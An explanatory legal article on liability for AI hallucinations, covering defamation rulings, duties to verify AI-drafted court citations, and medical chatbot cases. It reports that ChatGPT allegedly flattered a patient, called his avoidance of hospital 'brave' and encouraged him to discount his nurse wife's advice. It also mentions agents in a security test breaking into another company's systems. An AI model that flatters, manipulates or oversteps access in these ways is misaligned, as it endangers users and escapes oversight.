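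The second ground was fault, and the ABA Journal reports that the judge found neither negligence nor *actual malice*. Actual malice, which public figures must prove, is the American term for knowing that a statement is false or being reckless about whether it is true. OpenAI's warnings also helped here, because they were among the steps it had taken to protect people from errors. The third ground was that Walters had no damages to recover. He had suffered no actual loss, and he had not asked OpenAI for a retraction before suing, which Georgia law requires for punitive damages.

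The decision comes from a state trial court, so it doesn't bind other judges. Its reasoning about what the output meant also depends on Riehl being the reader. If a lender had asked ChatGPT about Walters during a background check, seen the word "embezzling" and refused a loan, a court might well have found that the lender reasonably took the accusation as fact.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

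The Munich Regional Court I (2026) gave much less weight to warnings and users' own checks in case 26 O 869/26, decided on 28 May 2026. Two related German publishing companies had sued Google over AI Overviews, the summaries its search engine writes above the list of links. On 20 January 2026, someone searched for the publisher's trading name, Verlagshaus24, with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began, "Yes, Verlagshaus24 (GeraMont Verlag) is known for dubious business practices". It went on to describe subscription traps, bills for phone calls that never took place and frequent name changes, and advised readers what to do about them.

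The system had mixed up the publishers with other companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's article about one of those companies, and the article did not mention the publishers.

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. The German Federal Court of Justice had held that a search engine is liable for conventional search results only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation, because nobody could use the internet if search engines had to check every page first. The Munich court held that the AI overviews were Google's own statements, mainly because they contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, but also because they presented an answer with new wording and structure. The court added that people can navigate the internet without AI summaries, and that Google, unlike a search engine listing strangers' pages, could compare each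 summary with its sources. For the same reasons, Google could not use the exemption in the EU's Digital Services Act for companies that only host other people's content.

Google also argued that users know they should not blindly trust AI and can follow the links. The court accepted that users might be able to check, but held that this does not excuse the person who made the statement. German press law already applies that principle to people who read only a newspaper's front page, and the court thought an overview was similar because it makes sense on its own. The overview contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no particular reason to check it. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

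The judges rejected reliance on users' general knowledge and on links, but the text itself carried no warning, so the decision leaves open what a prominent one would have achieved. A line such as "AI can make mistakes" might have changed how a reasonable reader understood the overview. It is unlikely to have prevented liability for an answer that begins with "Yes" and then lists the tricks of an alleged fraud.

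#### What the publishers won

The court granted an interim injunction, which applies until a full trial or a successful appeal. Google must not repeat most of the claims, and each breach can lead to a fine of up to €250,000. The order also applies outside Germany. The publishers had not asked for damages, but Google must pay 80% of the costs.

According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the court required Google to prove the damaging factual claims true, and Google could not. The court found that customer reviews complaining of poor service did not show that the publishers tricked people into subscriptions. It treated the statement that the publisher was known for dubious practices as an opinion. German law protects opinions strongly, but this one lost its protection because it rested on an invented connection with other firms. The court also gave the opinion less weight because an algorithm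 had produced it and no person held it.

The publishers' challenges to two statements failed. The first statement was that they worked with a particular debt collection agency. The court did not think this was damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers had not proved it false. The second was an alleged statement about unethical sales methods, which appeared in neither overview.

#### The appeal and related German cases

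On 12 June 2026 Google announced that it would appeal and described the case as one about "specific and narrow errors", according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). An appeal would go to the Munich Higher Regional Court. German procedure allows no further appeal in interim injunction cases, so the Federal Court of Justice may have to address the question in a different case.

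Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, describes three German decisions. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that a false AI Overview could be unlawful under competition law, but dismissed the claim because the overview was not false. Later that month, a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a false claim invented by a chatbot. In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court in Hamm reached a similar result under unfair competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. Vetrugno sees these cases as converging on the principle that a company is responsible for what its generative system tells the public. That is a fair reading of the results so far, but the decisions rest on different statutes and the Federal Court of Justice has not yet ruled.

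### Why the two courts reached different results

| | *Walters* (Georgia) | Munich |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | One journalist, who disproved the claim within 90 minutes | Anyone who made the search |
| Warnings | Several, which the journalist had seen | None in the overview |
| Complaint before the suit | No request for a retraction | A letter, an email and an online form |
| Fault | Required | Not required |
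| What the claimant wanted | Damages | An order to stop |

Much of the difference comes from the law. The Munich court (LG München I, 2026) did not have to find Google at fault before ordering it to stop, so the kind of evidence of care that OpenAI's warnings had provided was irrelevant. German courts can order a company to stop making a false statement without proof of loss, while American courts are reluctant to ban speech in advance and usually award money, which requires fault and often proof of loss.

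But the two cases would probably have ended differently even under the same law, because their facts differed. Both courts asked how a reasonable reader would understand the words. Riehl had seen repeated warnings and already doubted the answer, whereas a prospective magazine subscriber would have seen a confident "Yes" from Google. If the publishers had sued in Georgia, they could have argued that such readers took the overview as fact and that Google was at least careless after it received their complaint. If Walters had sued in Munich, he would not have needed to prove fault, but he would still have had to explain how a statement that its only reader disbelieved had harmed his reputation.

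There is still disagreement about how much to expect of readers. The more a company relies on warnings, the more it has to argue that nobody should believe its product's answers. That argument was easier for OpenAI to make in 2023, when chatbots were new, than it is for a company that now puts AI answers at the top of its search results.

*Moffatt v Air Canada*, the negligence case about a chatbot's wrong answer on bereavement fares, supports the Munich court on this point. The answer linked to the airline's page with the correct rule, but the tribunal still ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 in damages, interest and fees. A link to correct information is therefore weak protection for a company whose chatbot contradicts that information. The company would be in a better position if the chatbot told the customer to rely on the linked page and explained why its own answer was doubtful.

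### Once the company has been told

A complaint changes a company's position because the company can no longer say it did not know about the statement. The publishers' lawyer wrote to Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed to an online form, which the lawyer then used. On 10 February a search still produced a similar overview. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

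The Munich court left open whether a company must check its AI's statements before anyone complains, because Google had received a complaint and still had not compared the overview with its sources. It held that after a complaint the duty covers more than obvious violations. The judges reasoned that otherwise the publishers would have had nobody to sue, because the linked websites had never made the claims and Google could have ignored any complaint that took some effort to investigate.

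By the time of the hearing, Google's system was producing different text, with an express warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Even this explicit correction did not defeat the claim. The court thought the false statement could reappear because Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if it did. A company in Google's position could offer that undertaking only if it was confident that it could control the output.

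Controlling a false statement by an AI system is harder than correcting a newspaper article. The overviews of 20 and 26 January made similar accusations in different words, so a filter that blocked the first would have missed the second. A lasting correction has to deal with the cause. If the system relied on an old fee schedule, someone has to replace the schedule. If it confused two companies, the developer may need to block that connection, test many versions of the question, and test again whenever the model changes. The company also needs to reach people who have already read the false statement. Correcting a fee today does not help customers who bought the fund last month, unless the bank kept a record of who asked.

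In the United States, a company's failure to act on complaints may establish the fault that Walters could not prove. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's chatbots falsely described him as a child rapist and linked him to a white supremacist. He says he emailed Google's engineers and corresponded with its lawyers before suing in October 2025. "In response, Google sat back and did nothing," his complaint alleges, as quoted in the ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), an American law blog, suggested that publishing the statements after Google's staff and lawyers knew of them might amount to actual malice. The knowledge of people at Google matters because the chatbot has none in the legal sense.

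On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. At that stage a court assumes the claimant's allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Google knew or failed to act. The judge applied ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions about AI for later, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

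One of those questions concerns Starbuck's allegation that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its model. He says he learned this from the chatbot. Before the parties had exchanged evidence, the judge was unwilling to rule out that the chatbot could examine its own programming. There is good reason to doubt that it can, because a model's account of how it was built can be as unsupported as anything else it writes, and Starbuck is himself suing over statements he says this chatbot made up.

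The argument from notice is much stronger, though Google could answer that knowing about one false sentence is different from knowing that the system will write another next month for another user. That answer becomes less convincing with each complaint about the same accusation. If courts accept the argument from notice, a company that ignores complaints would be worse off than one that never received any. The sensible response is to provide a working complaints address and give someone the power to suspend the output while they investigate.

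### Duties to disclose AI and duties to disclose doubt

Laws increasingly require companies to tell people that they are dealing with AI, but few require companies to say when nobody has checked what the AI wrote.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is the most important of the first kind. Under the Act as adopted, it generally applies from 2 August 2026. If a system deals directly with people, its developer must design it so that they know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. Developers must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. A deployer that publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

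A bank could comply with all of this and still misquote its fees. A customer who reads "You are chatting with our AI assistant" knows they are talking to an AI, but not whether the 0.2% came from the current prospectus. Article 50 is also unlikely to help a customer who sues. The Munich court, ruling before that date, read the parts of the AI Act then in force as offering only a complaint to a regulator, alongside any existing claims under national law. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, similarly require services to mark AI-generated content as such.

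Article 50's exception for reviewed text comes closest to addressing accuracy, because it gives companies a reason to have someone check the text. California's law on AI-written messages to patients contains a similar exception, and some courts require lawyers to certify that they have checked AI-drafted filings. These rules link disclosure to human review, but none requires the system to mark which of its statements are doubtful. The duty recognised by the Hangzhou court, to warn users that answers might be wrong, goes further, but a general disclaimer can satisfy it, and that kind of warning seems to help readers least.

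New York's Senate Bill 7263, as introduced in 2025, would make the owner or operator of a chatbot liable if the chatbot gave substantive advice that it would be a crime for an unlicensed person to give, in fields such as medicine and law. People harmed by the advice could sue for their actual losses, and for legal costs if the violation was wilful. The operator would have to disclose that the chatbot is not human, but disclosure alone would not protect the operator from liability.

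The bill is closer to the Munich ruling than to *Walters* on disclaimers. Its test is whether the chatbot acted like a licensed professional, regardless of how accurate the advice was. An operator's safest response would be to decline whole categories of questions, including many that its system would answer correctly. In the terms of the earlier example, the operator would set the threshold by subject rather than by confidence. A chatbot would have to refuse both an easy question about a common painkiller and a hard one about a child on dialysis if answering them counted as practising medicine. Courts would have to decide where general information ends and professional advice begins, much as they already do when an unlicensed person is accused of giving legal advice.

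## Legal work: checking authorities before they reach a court

Lawyers support their arguments with authorities, mainly statutes and earlier court decisions. Anyone with access to a legal database can look up an authority and compare it with the filing's description of it. Unsupported claims are therefore easier to find in a court filing than in a medical note, and judges have often had to decide who is responsible for them. They hold the person who signed the filing responsible, whatever software drafted it. It is much less clear whether the software's developer is also responsible.

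### Five checks

Lawyers need to check what a cited case says as well as whether it exists, as the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) illustrates. Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer in Kentucky, was appealing a drug offender's sentence. He had a staff member upload court documents to CoCounsel, the AI system in the Westlaw legal database, and then spent six hours adding to its draft. The appeal judges grew suspicious because the brief's file name was still "CoCounsel Skill Results". They found three quotations that did not appear in the sources cited for them, though those sources were all real. The brief also misdescribed two decisions.

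Five checks on every authority would catch errors like these.

| Check | How to do it | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Does the authority exist? | Look up the citation in a legal database and match the name, court and year. | Invented cases, and real names with false citations |
| Is the quotation exact? | Search the text for the quoted words and read the passage around them. | Invented, altered or misleadingly cut quotations |
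| Does it support the proposition? | Read what the court decided and which facts the decision depended on. | Reversed outcomes and irrelevant cases |
| Is it still good law? | Use a citator, a service that lists later decisions affecting a case, and check for changes to statutes. | Overruled decisions and repealed or amended laws |
| Who signed? | Record who read each authority, and have the signer confirm the record. | Work that each person assumed someone else had checked |

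Every part of a citation matters in the first check. In the dispute behind *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, a woman without a lawyer cited *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.*, supposedly a 2013 decision of a federal court in South Carolina. According to Nippon Life's complaint (2026), the citation leads to an unrelated case about overtime pay. But the Illinois Supreme Court decided a real case called *Carr v. Gateway* in 2011, which also concerned arbitration, so someone who searched only for the name might have been reassured. Asking the chatbot does not verify a citation and can reinforce the error. When asked whether it knew the case, ChatGPT answered yes and gave a summary that repeated the false citation.

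All three of Howe's false quotations would have passed the first check. According to one, the Sixth Circuit ruled in *United States v. Washington* that "simply facilitating the offense" was not enough to justify a longer sentence. A search of the opinion would have shown that the words were not there. Removing the quotation marks would not have corrected the brief, because it also claimed that the court had reversed the increase in *Washington*, when the court had upheld it. In the other misdescribed case, *United States v. Anthony*, the court did set aside an increase, but because of how the trial judge had counted participants. The defendant had admitted being a supervisor, so the case did not help Howe's client.

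In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, another Sixth Circuit case, briefs quoted an earlier decision on when a losing claim is frivolous. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) explains that the decision didn't contain the quotation and was about which local market should set lawyers' fees, not about frivolous claims.

Checking a sample of citations is a sensible way to estimate a tool's error rate, but it is a poor substitute for checking every citation in a brief, because the court will read the whole brief. If each citation has a 2% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, a brief with 30 citations has a 45% chance of containing at least one error. If exactly one citation is wrong, a lawyer who checks ten at random has only a one in three chance of finding it.

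Software can do much of the first two checks, since they consist of matching text. The third requires judging what a case decided, and a second AI system may repeat the first system's mistake. A lawyer therefore still has to read the decision, or at least the parts that matter to the argument.

### The duties behind the checks

In civil cases in US federal trial courts, the main duty comes from Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11. A lawyer, or a party without one, must sign every filing. By presenting it, the signer certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that existing law supports its legal arguments or that there is a serious argument for changing the law. Honestly believing that a cited case exists is therefore no defence if a reasonable lawyer would have checked, although some courts require bad faith when the judge, rather than the other side, raises the matter.

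*Farris* was a criminal appeal, so the Sixth Circuit relied instead on lawyers' general duties of competence and candour. It held that lawyers must verify the citations and propositions they submit, whatever tools they use, including those from trusted legal publishers. Howe had also failed in his duty to supervise, because he left staff to oversee the AI's work instead of overseeing it himself or assigning another lawyer to do so.

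The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, is the best-known guidance on generative AI for American lawyers. It is advisory and interprets model rules that each state adapts. Under the opinion, lawyers don't have to become experts in AI, but they need a reasonable understanding of what their tool can and can't do. The amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task, so a list of ideas for an argument needs less checking than a brief. Lawyers must always check the citations in court filings and correct any errors.

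The leading English decision is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which the High Court decided together with *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*. In *Ayinde*, a barrister's written case against a local council cited five decisions that did not exist. In *Al-Haroun*, a solicitor relied on the client's research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database or the official law reports, before using them in their work. It also expected the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to ensure this. Possible consequences range from a public reprimand to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police.

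Some courts have put the duty to verify into their rules. Under the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Amendments* (2026), anyone who signs a filing in the state's courts, including people without lawyers, represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The rule took effect on 15 June 2026. After giving the signer a chance to respond, a judge who finds a breach can reprimand the signer, order payment of the other side's costs, or dismiss the case.

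The wording is stricter than Rule 11 in one respect. Florida's older requirement of "good grounds" depends on the signer's knowledge and belief, but the new requirement about authorities does not. A careful lawyer misled by an error in a commercial database would be in breach, although the judge could decline to impose a sanction. The rule is also narrower than the five checks, because it does not cover a filing that accurately cites a real case after another court has overruled it. Florida would have to deal with that under the older requirement.

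Several Florida courts had ordered lawyers to disclose their use of AI. The state's supreme court called those orders reasonable but replaced them, and it now forbids local courts to impose such requirements. This makes sense if the aim is accuracy, because a judge who knows which software a lawyer used still has to find any invented cases.

### How many cases have reached the courts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations in legal filings. In late December 2025 it held 712 decisions, about 90% of them issued that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). In April 2026 it held about 1,300, some 800 of them from US courts, according to heise's *AI hallucinations in court*. The blog post *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*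 (2026) gives a count of 1,545 on 4 June. By 10 October the total was 2,184, an increase of about five decisions a day since June.

Charlotin lists 50 decisions dated 9 to 23 January 2026, of which 28 involved self-represented parties, 21 involved lawyers and one involved a prosecutor. Courts were more lenient with self-represented parties. A warning was the only recorded outcome for 16 of the 28, compared with four of the 21 lawyers.

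The same 50 entries give some idea of what each check would have found. Invented material appears in 47 of them, misrepresented sources in 17, false quotations in ten and overturned decisions in two, with many entries listing more than one problem. Looking up every citation would have exposed a problem in nearly all of these entries. That is partly because an invented case is the easiest error for a judge to notice, so misread cases and outdated rules are probably much more common in AI-drafted filings than these figures suggest.

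The database can't show how often AI-drafted filings contain errors, because nobody knows how many such filings there are. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, cites two studies that found writing flagged as AI-generated in over 18% of filings by people without lawyers. That suggests a very large number of filings, although such detection methods can be wrong. The count of decisions also leaves out:

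- errors that nobody noticed, or that a lawyer corrected before a judge commented on them;
- cases in which one side merely accused the other of relying on hallucinations;
- false citations that had nothing to do with AI;
- bad advice, contracts and letters that never reached a court.

Some entries are also matters of judgment, since the database lists the use of AI as implied for 44 of the 50 January decisions. A few people may have copied a bad citation from an old brief or invented it themselves. The growth since 2025 also reflects closer scrutiny, because judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for.

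### How sanctions have changed

The first prominent case was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. A New York lawyer used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against an airline, and a colleague signed the resulting brief without reading the cases. Six of the decisions it cited did not exist. The judge ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000, and to write to the client and to the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions. He particularly criticized them for not admitting the problem after the airline and the court questioned the citations.

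Some penalties are now much larger. Dinsmore & Shohl's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* puts the cost to the two lawyers in *Whiting* at over $100,000, and heise reports a similar total for a lawyer in a federal case in Oregon. These totals can include the other side's legal fees, so they depend on how much work the false citations caused and how badly the lawyer behaved.

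In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit refused to pay Howe for the appeal, removed him from the case and sent its opinion to the officials responsible for discipline, but it did not fine him. It acknowledged that he had admitted his mistakes promptly and that no court appeared to have dealt with such misconduct by him before. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs. Lawyers' mistakes have also harmed clients in other countries. Charlotin records that, because lawyers cited invented cases, a Tel Aviv court dismissed a claim and a Nazareth court denied a successful party its legal costs, both in January 2026.

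Courts disagree on how severely to punish lawyers for unverified citations. The law firm Kegler Brown compares *Farris* with *Dec v. Mullin*, which the Seventh Circuit decided four days earlier, and finds that the two courts agree on the duty to verify but differ on how harshly to punish a breach. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a federal judge in California imposed no sanction for citing a non-existent case because the lawyer's side had relied on Bloomberg Law, a research service, and had been neither reckless nor dishonest. Charlotin also records that Britain's Upper Tribunal referred a lawyer in *Munir*, an immigration case, to a professional regulator in November 2025.

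Admitting an error quickly seems to help almost everywhere. The American Bar Association's model rules also require lawyers to correct any false statement of law they have made to a court. A lawyer who finds an invented case in their own brief after filing it should tell the court at once, even if the other side hasn't noticed.

### How reliable are the legal research tools?

Howe used a product that one of the largest legal publishers built for lawyers. Magesh and colleagues' study is still the best-known test of such products. The study found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, as the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes. Those figures describe 2024 versions, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

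The researchers wrote 202 questions and set their method before running the test. Some questions were ordinary research, some depended on a particular state's law or a recent change in the law, some asked for simple facts about a case, and some contained a false assumption, included to test whether the tool would correct it. Legal experts then graded each answer. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated about 17% of the time and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research about 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database.

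Ask Practical Law AI's 17% hallucination rate makes it look more reliable than it is, because more than 60% of its answers were incomplete, meaning that it refused to answer or gave no proper support. Of the complete answers, over 40% contained a hallucination.

Thomson Reuters objected to an early version of the study because it covered Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a limited collection of guides, instead of the Westlaw research tool. The researchers had asked for access to the Westlaw tool but had not received it. When they later tested it, it did worse. Thomson Reuters then said its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the kinds of questions customers ask. The company had a fair point, since the study's questions were not a sample of ordinary use, but outsiders could not check its test, and 90% accuracy would still mean that one answer in ten was wrong.

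Newer tests have been more favourable to AI tools. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial of 127 law students, found that students using Vincent AI, a legal tool with retrieval, produced about as many hallucinations as students working without AI. Those using OpenAI's o1-preview, which had no legal database, produced more. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI put 200 questions about American law to three specialist tools and to ChatGPT. All four scored between 74% and 78%, compared with 69% for lawyers working without AI. The scores combined accuracy with the quality of the sources and the form of the answer, so they can't be converted into hallucination rates. The test didn't include the research tools of Thomson Reuters or LexisNexis.

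The comparison with human lawyers can help a firm decide whether to buy a tool. It doesn't reduce the signer's duty, because a lawyer who misreads a case without AI is also responsible for the mistake. *Farris* and *Gharavi* are too few to give an error rate, but they are good evidence that lawyers who subscribe to a reputable database still need to do the five checks.

### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

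The signer in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI* was not a lawyer, and the opposing party, the American insurer Nippon Life, is trying to make the developer pay. The following account comes from Nippon Life's complaint of March 2026, and the court has not yet tested it.

Graciela Dela Torre sued the insurer for ending her disability benefits. She settled in January 2024, gave up all further claims, and agreed to a dismissal that barred her from suing again. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, and her lawyer explained that she couldn't. She uploaded his letter to ChatGPT and asked whether he was "gaslighting" her, and the reply was yes. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case. The judge denied it in February 2025 because second thoughts about a settlement were not a valid reason to reopen.

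By then she had filed another 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices. She later added Nippon Life to a second lawsuit, in which she filed 44 motions and similar requests and repeatedly asked the court to accept disputed facts as established. The insurer is claiming about $300,000 for legal costs and other expenses, plus $10 million in punitive damages, and wants the court to bar OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

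The complaint makes three claims:

- **Interference with a contract.** Nippon Life must show that OpenAI knew about the settlement and intentionally persuaded Dela Torre to break it. It argues that OpenAI knew because she had described the settlement to ChatGPT.
- **Abuse of process.** Dela Torre allegedly used the courts to take revenge on the insurer, and OpenAI allegedly helped by drafting her filings.
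- **Practising law without a licence.** Illinois's Attorney Act forbids anyone to practise law without one, and Nippon Life argues that ChatGPT did so by giving advice and preparing court papers.

OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot isn't a person and doesn't use "any degree of legal knowledge or skill" (quoted in RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*). The company adds that Dela Torre had every right to represent herself with the help of a tool, and that the judges in her own cases were responsible for dealing with any bad arguments. It also points out that users agree not to treat ChatGPT as a substitute for professional advice.

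Kalish accuses OpenAI of wanting to "have its cake and eat it too" by praising ChatGPT's legal help while describing it as a machine that predicts words. These positions are less contradictory than Kalish suggests, because a tool can be useful without knowing or intending anything. OpenAI faces a harder question about what the company itself knew and intended when it offered a product that drafts court filings.

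Nippon Life's reply concentrates on that question. It argues that OpenAI is responsible for its tool, that the way OpenAI trained the model showed its intent, and that its monitoring of conversations made it aware of Dela Torre's. The insurer has also cited OpenAI's account of an incident in which its AI agents broke into another company's systems, because OpenAI described the agents as going to "extreme lengths" to reach a goal. That seems weak evidence, since the behaviour of other agents in a security test reveals little about whether anyone at OpenAI meant to upset a disability settlement in Illinois. The monitoring argument is better but still difficult, because scanning millions of conversations for abuse with software doesn't make the company's staff aware of each one. Knowledge would be much easier to prove if Nippon Life had told OpenAI about the filings while they were arriving,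 but the complaint doesn't allege that it did.

The licensing claim may depend on which statute the insurer chose. Illinois has a separate 1917 law that bans corporations from providing legal services. Kalish considers it the obvious fit, but Nippon Life didn't plead it. A ruling that the older Attorney Act doesn't cover ChatGPT would therefore leave open whether the 1917 law covers OpenAI.

The case was still pending on 9 October 2026. Even a win for Nippon Life might establish little about unsupported claims, because the invented *Carr* decision caused only a small part of its loss. If every citation had been real, the insurer would still have had to answer dozens of motions in cases it had already settled. Stanford Law School also attributes the underlying failure to design, not hallucination. The school's companion article, *Architectural Negligence*, predicts that Nippon Life will attack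 ChatGPT's design instead of its words, partly to avoid Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for content that other people provide.

### Why the lawyer's position is clearer than the developer's

A lawyer who files an invented case breaks a duty owed to the court. The judge can act without proof that the citation changed the result or cost anyone money, and without knowing how the error arose. The lawyer signed the filing, had the means to check it, and can't pass the duty on to a junior colleague or a software company. None of this depends on new law about AI, which is why courts in many places quickly reached the same answer.

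A developer signs nothing and makes no representation to the court. Anyone suing it must rely on an ordinary legal claim, and each presents an obstacle. Courts are cautious about negligence claims for purely financial loss. Interference with a contract requires knowledge and intent. Product liability usually requires an injury or damaged property. The opposing party also has an unusual difficulty, because it never believed the false statement and lost money only by responding to it. The developer can also argue that a person chose to file the document and promised the court that it was accurate.

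A client whose case fails because of an invented authority would normally sue the lawyer, who owed the client a duty of care and had the chance to catch the error. The lawyer might then try to recover any damages from the company that sold the tool, but that claim would depend mainly on the contract and on what the company promised. American regulators can also act against exaggerated advertising without waiting for a client to lose a case, as the Federal Trade Commission did with DoNotPay, which called its product a "robot lawyer".

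People without lawyers have the hardest time checking authorities. They have the same duties as lawyers under Rule 11 and Florida's new rule, but many have no subscription to a citator and little experience of reading cases. They can use free databases to check whether a decision exists and to search its text for a quotation. Deciding whether the decision supports an argument is much harder for them, and this difficulty is often why they asked a chatbot.

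### AI output as evidence and proposed Rule 707

The five checks apply to legal authorities, but parties may also want to use an AI system's statements as evidence of facts. Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to review a claimant's medical records, and the system reports that the claimant had back pain before an accident. If a medical expert relies on that report in court, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the insurer to show that the expert's methods are reliable. The rule does not clearly apply if an office clerk who merely ran the software presents the report.

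In an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), law professor Jeffrey Bellin says that no rule of evidence squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the same reliability tests to AI output offered without an expert. The judiciary published a first version for comment in August 2025. Most commenters thought its term "machine-generated" was too broad, according to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). Some saw no need for a rule yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagreed because they believed such evidence was already appearing in court, especially in criminal cases.

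The committee revised the draft in May 2026. The draft now refers to "artificial intelligence", requires advance notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. A judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Some commentators had suggested unbiased validation tests, and measuring how often the system makes unsupported claims about similar medical records would be a natural example. That rate alone should not be enough, because the judge would still need to know whether anything in this claimant's records mentioned back pain. The draft's definition may also cause trouble, because it covers systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions", and a party could argue that a summary of documents is none of these.

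The committee did not recommend adopting even the revised version. The judiciary's Standing Committee, which oversees the process, sent it back for further study in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The advisory committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether a rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's prominent AI project.

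Bellin instead proposes using the hearsay rule, which generally excludes out-of-court statements. The committee doubts that the rule applies, because its usual remedy is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. For now, a party facing AI output offered without an expert has to rely on general objections, such as that the other side hasn't shown the output is what they claim it is, or that its power to mislead the jury far outweighs its value as evidence.

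## Medical use: advice to patients and drafts for clinicians

Medical claims are often harder to check than legal citations, because the facts behind them may exist only in a patient's body or in a conversation that nobody recorded. How a false claim leads to injury depends largely on who reads it first. When a chatbot advises a patient directly, the patient is usually the only person who can stop the error, and they asked because they didn't know the answer. When a tool drafts a note or a recommendation for a clinician, a trained person reads the draft before it affects anyone, and a nurse or pharmacist may catch a mistake the clinician misses.

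Wrong advice from a chatbot often harms patients by leading them not to do something they should, such as go to hospital. An error in a clinical note can go unnoticed for a long time. If an AI scribe writes "no known allergies" for someone allergic to penicillin, the error may cause no harm until a different doctor prescribes penicillin a year later.

Patients also affect the answers they get. The *Complaint* (2026) filed against OpenAI by the Florida Attorney General's Office cites an experiment by Bean and colleagues, in which people who used AI to work out what was wrong with a fictional patient did no better than people without it. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they received the whole case description, but volunteers using the same models did so only about a third of the time. When two volunteers described a bleed around the brain in very similar words,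 the AI correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. A developer's test on complete, well-written cases is therefore a poor guide to how safe the system is for patients.

### What *Winters v. OpenAI* alleges

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July 2026. The account below comes from Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), and no court has tested it.

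Winters began using ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, in June 2024. That October he asked why his thigh sometimes went numb. ChatGPT listed possible causes and advised him to consult a healthcare provider. As his questions became more personal and frequent, that advice allegedly became rare. By March 2025 ChatGPT was giving him a daily dosing schedule for supplements.

On 4 June 2025 Winters had a dizzy spell at home. Four days later a worse one made him abandon a sermon. Emergency staff examined him and thought he appeared stable. ChatGPT attributed the dizziness to dysautonomia, a malfunction of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure. It allegedly told him he was already doing "90% of what a dysautonomia-aware clinic would recommend". He spent most of the next five weeks in a recliner. On 10 June he had to crawl to the bathroom, and sent ChatGPT a photograph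 of the floor between him and his chair. The reply explained how to scoot back but did not tell him to get medical help.

When Winters mentioned that people in his church thought he was crazy not to go to hospital, ChatGPT called his choice "incredibly brave". Later it allegedly told him that his condition would not become serious until he had another eight to ten episodes. On 13 July he asked about tenderness in his groin, and ChatGPT described it as "not something dangerous". Hours later he had a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block the arteries of the lungs. He survived, but he says he lost his career and his home.

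At least three of these statements look like unsupported claims: the diagnosis, the threshold of eight to ten episodes, and the reassurance about his groin. One hospital doctor later wrote, "I do not believe he has any dysautonomia". ChatGPT also allegedly used the language of Winters's faith, praised him, and encouraged him to discount the advice of his wife, a registered nurse. This way of speaking may have made him more likely to believe the false claims, but a reviewer checking the answers claim by claim would not have recorded it as an error.

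### The claims and OpenAI's answer

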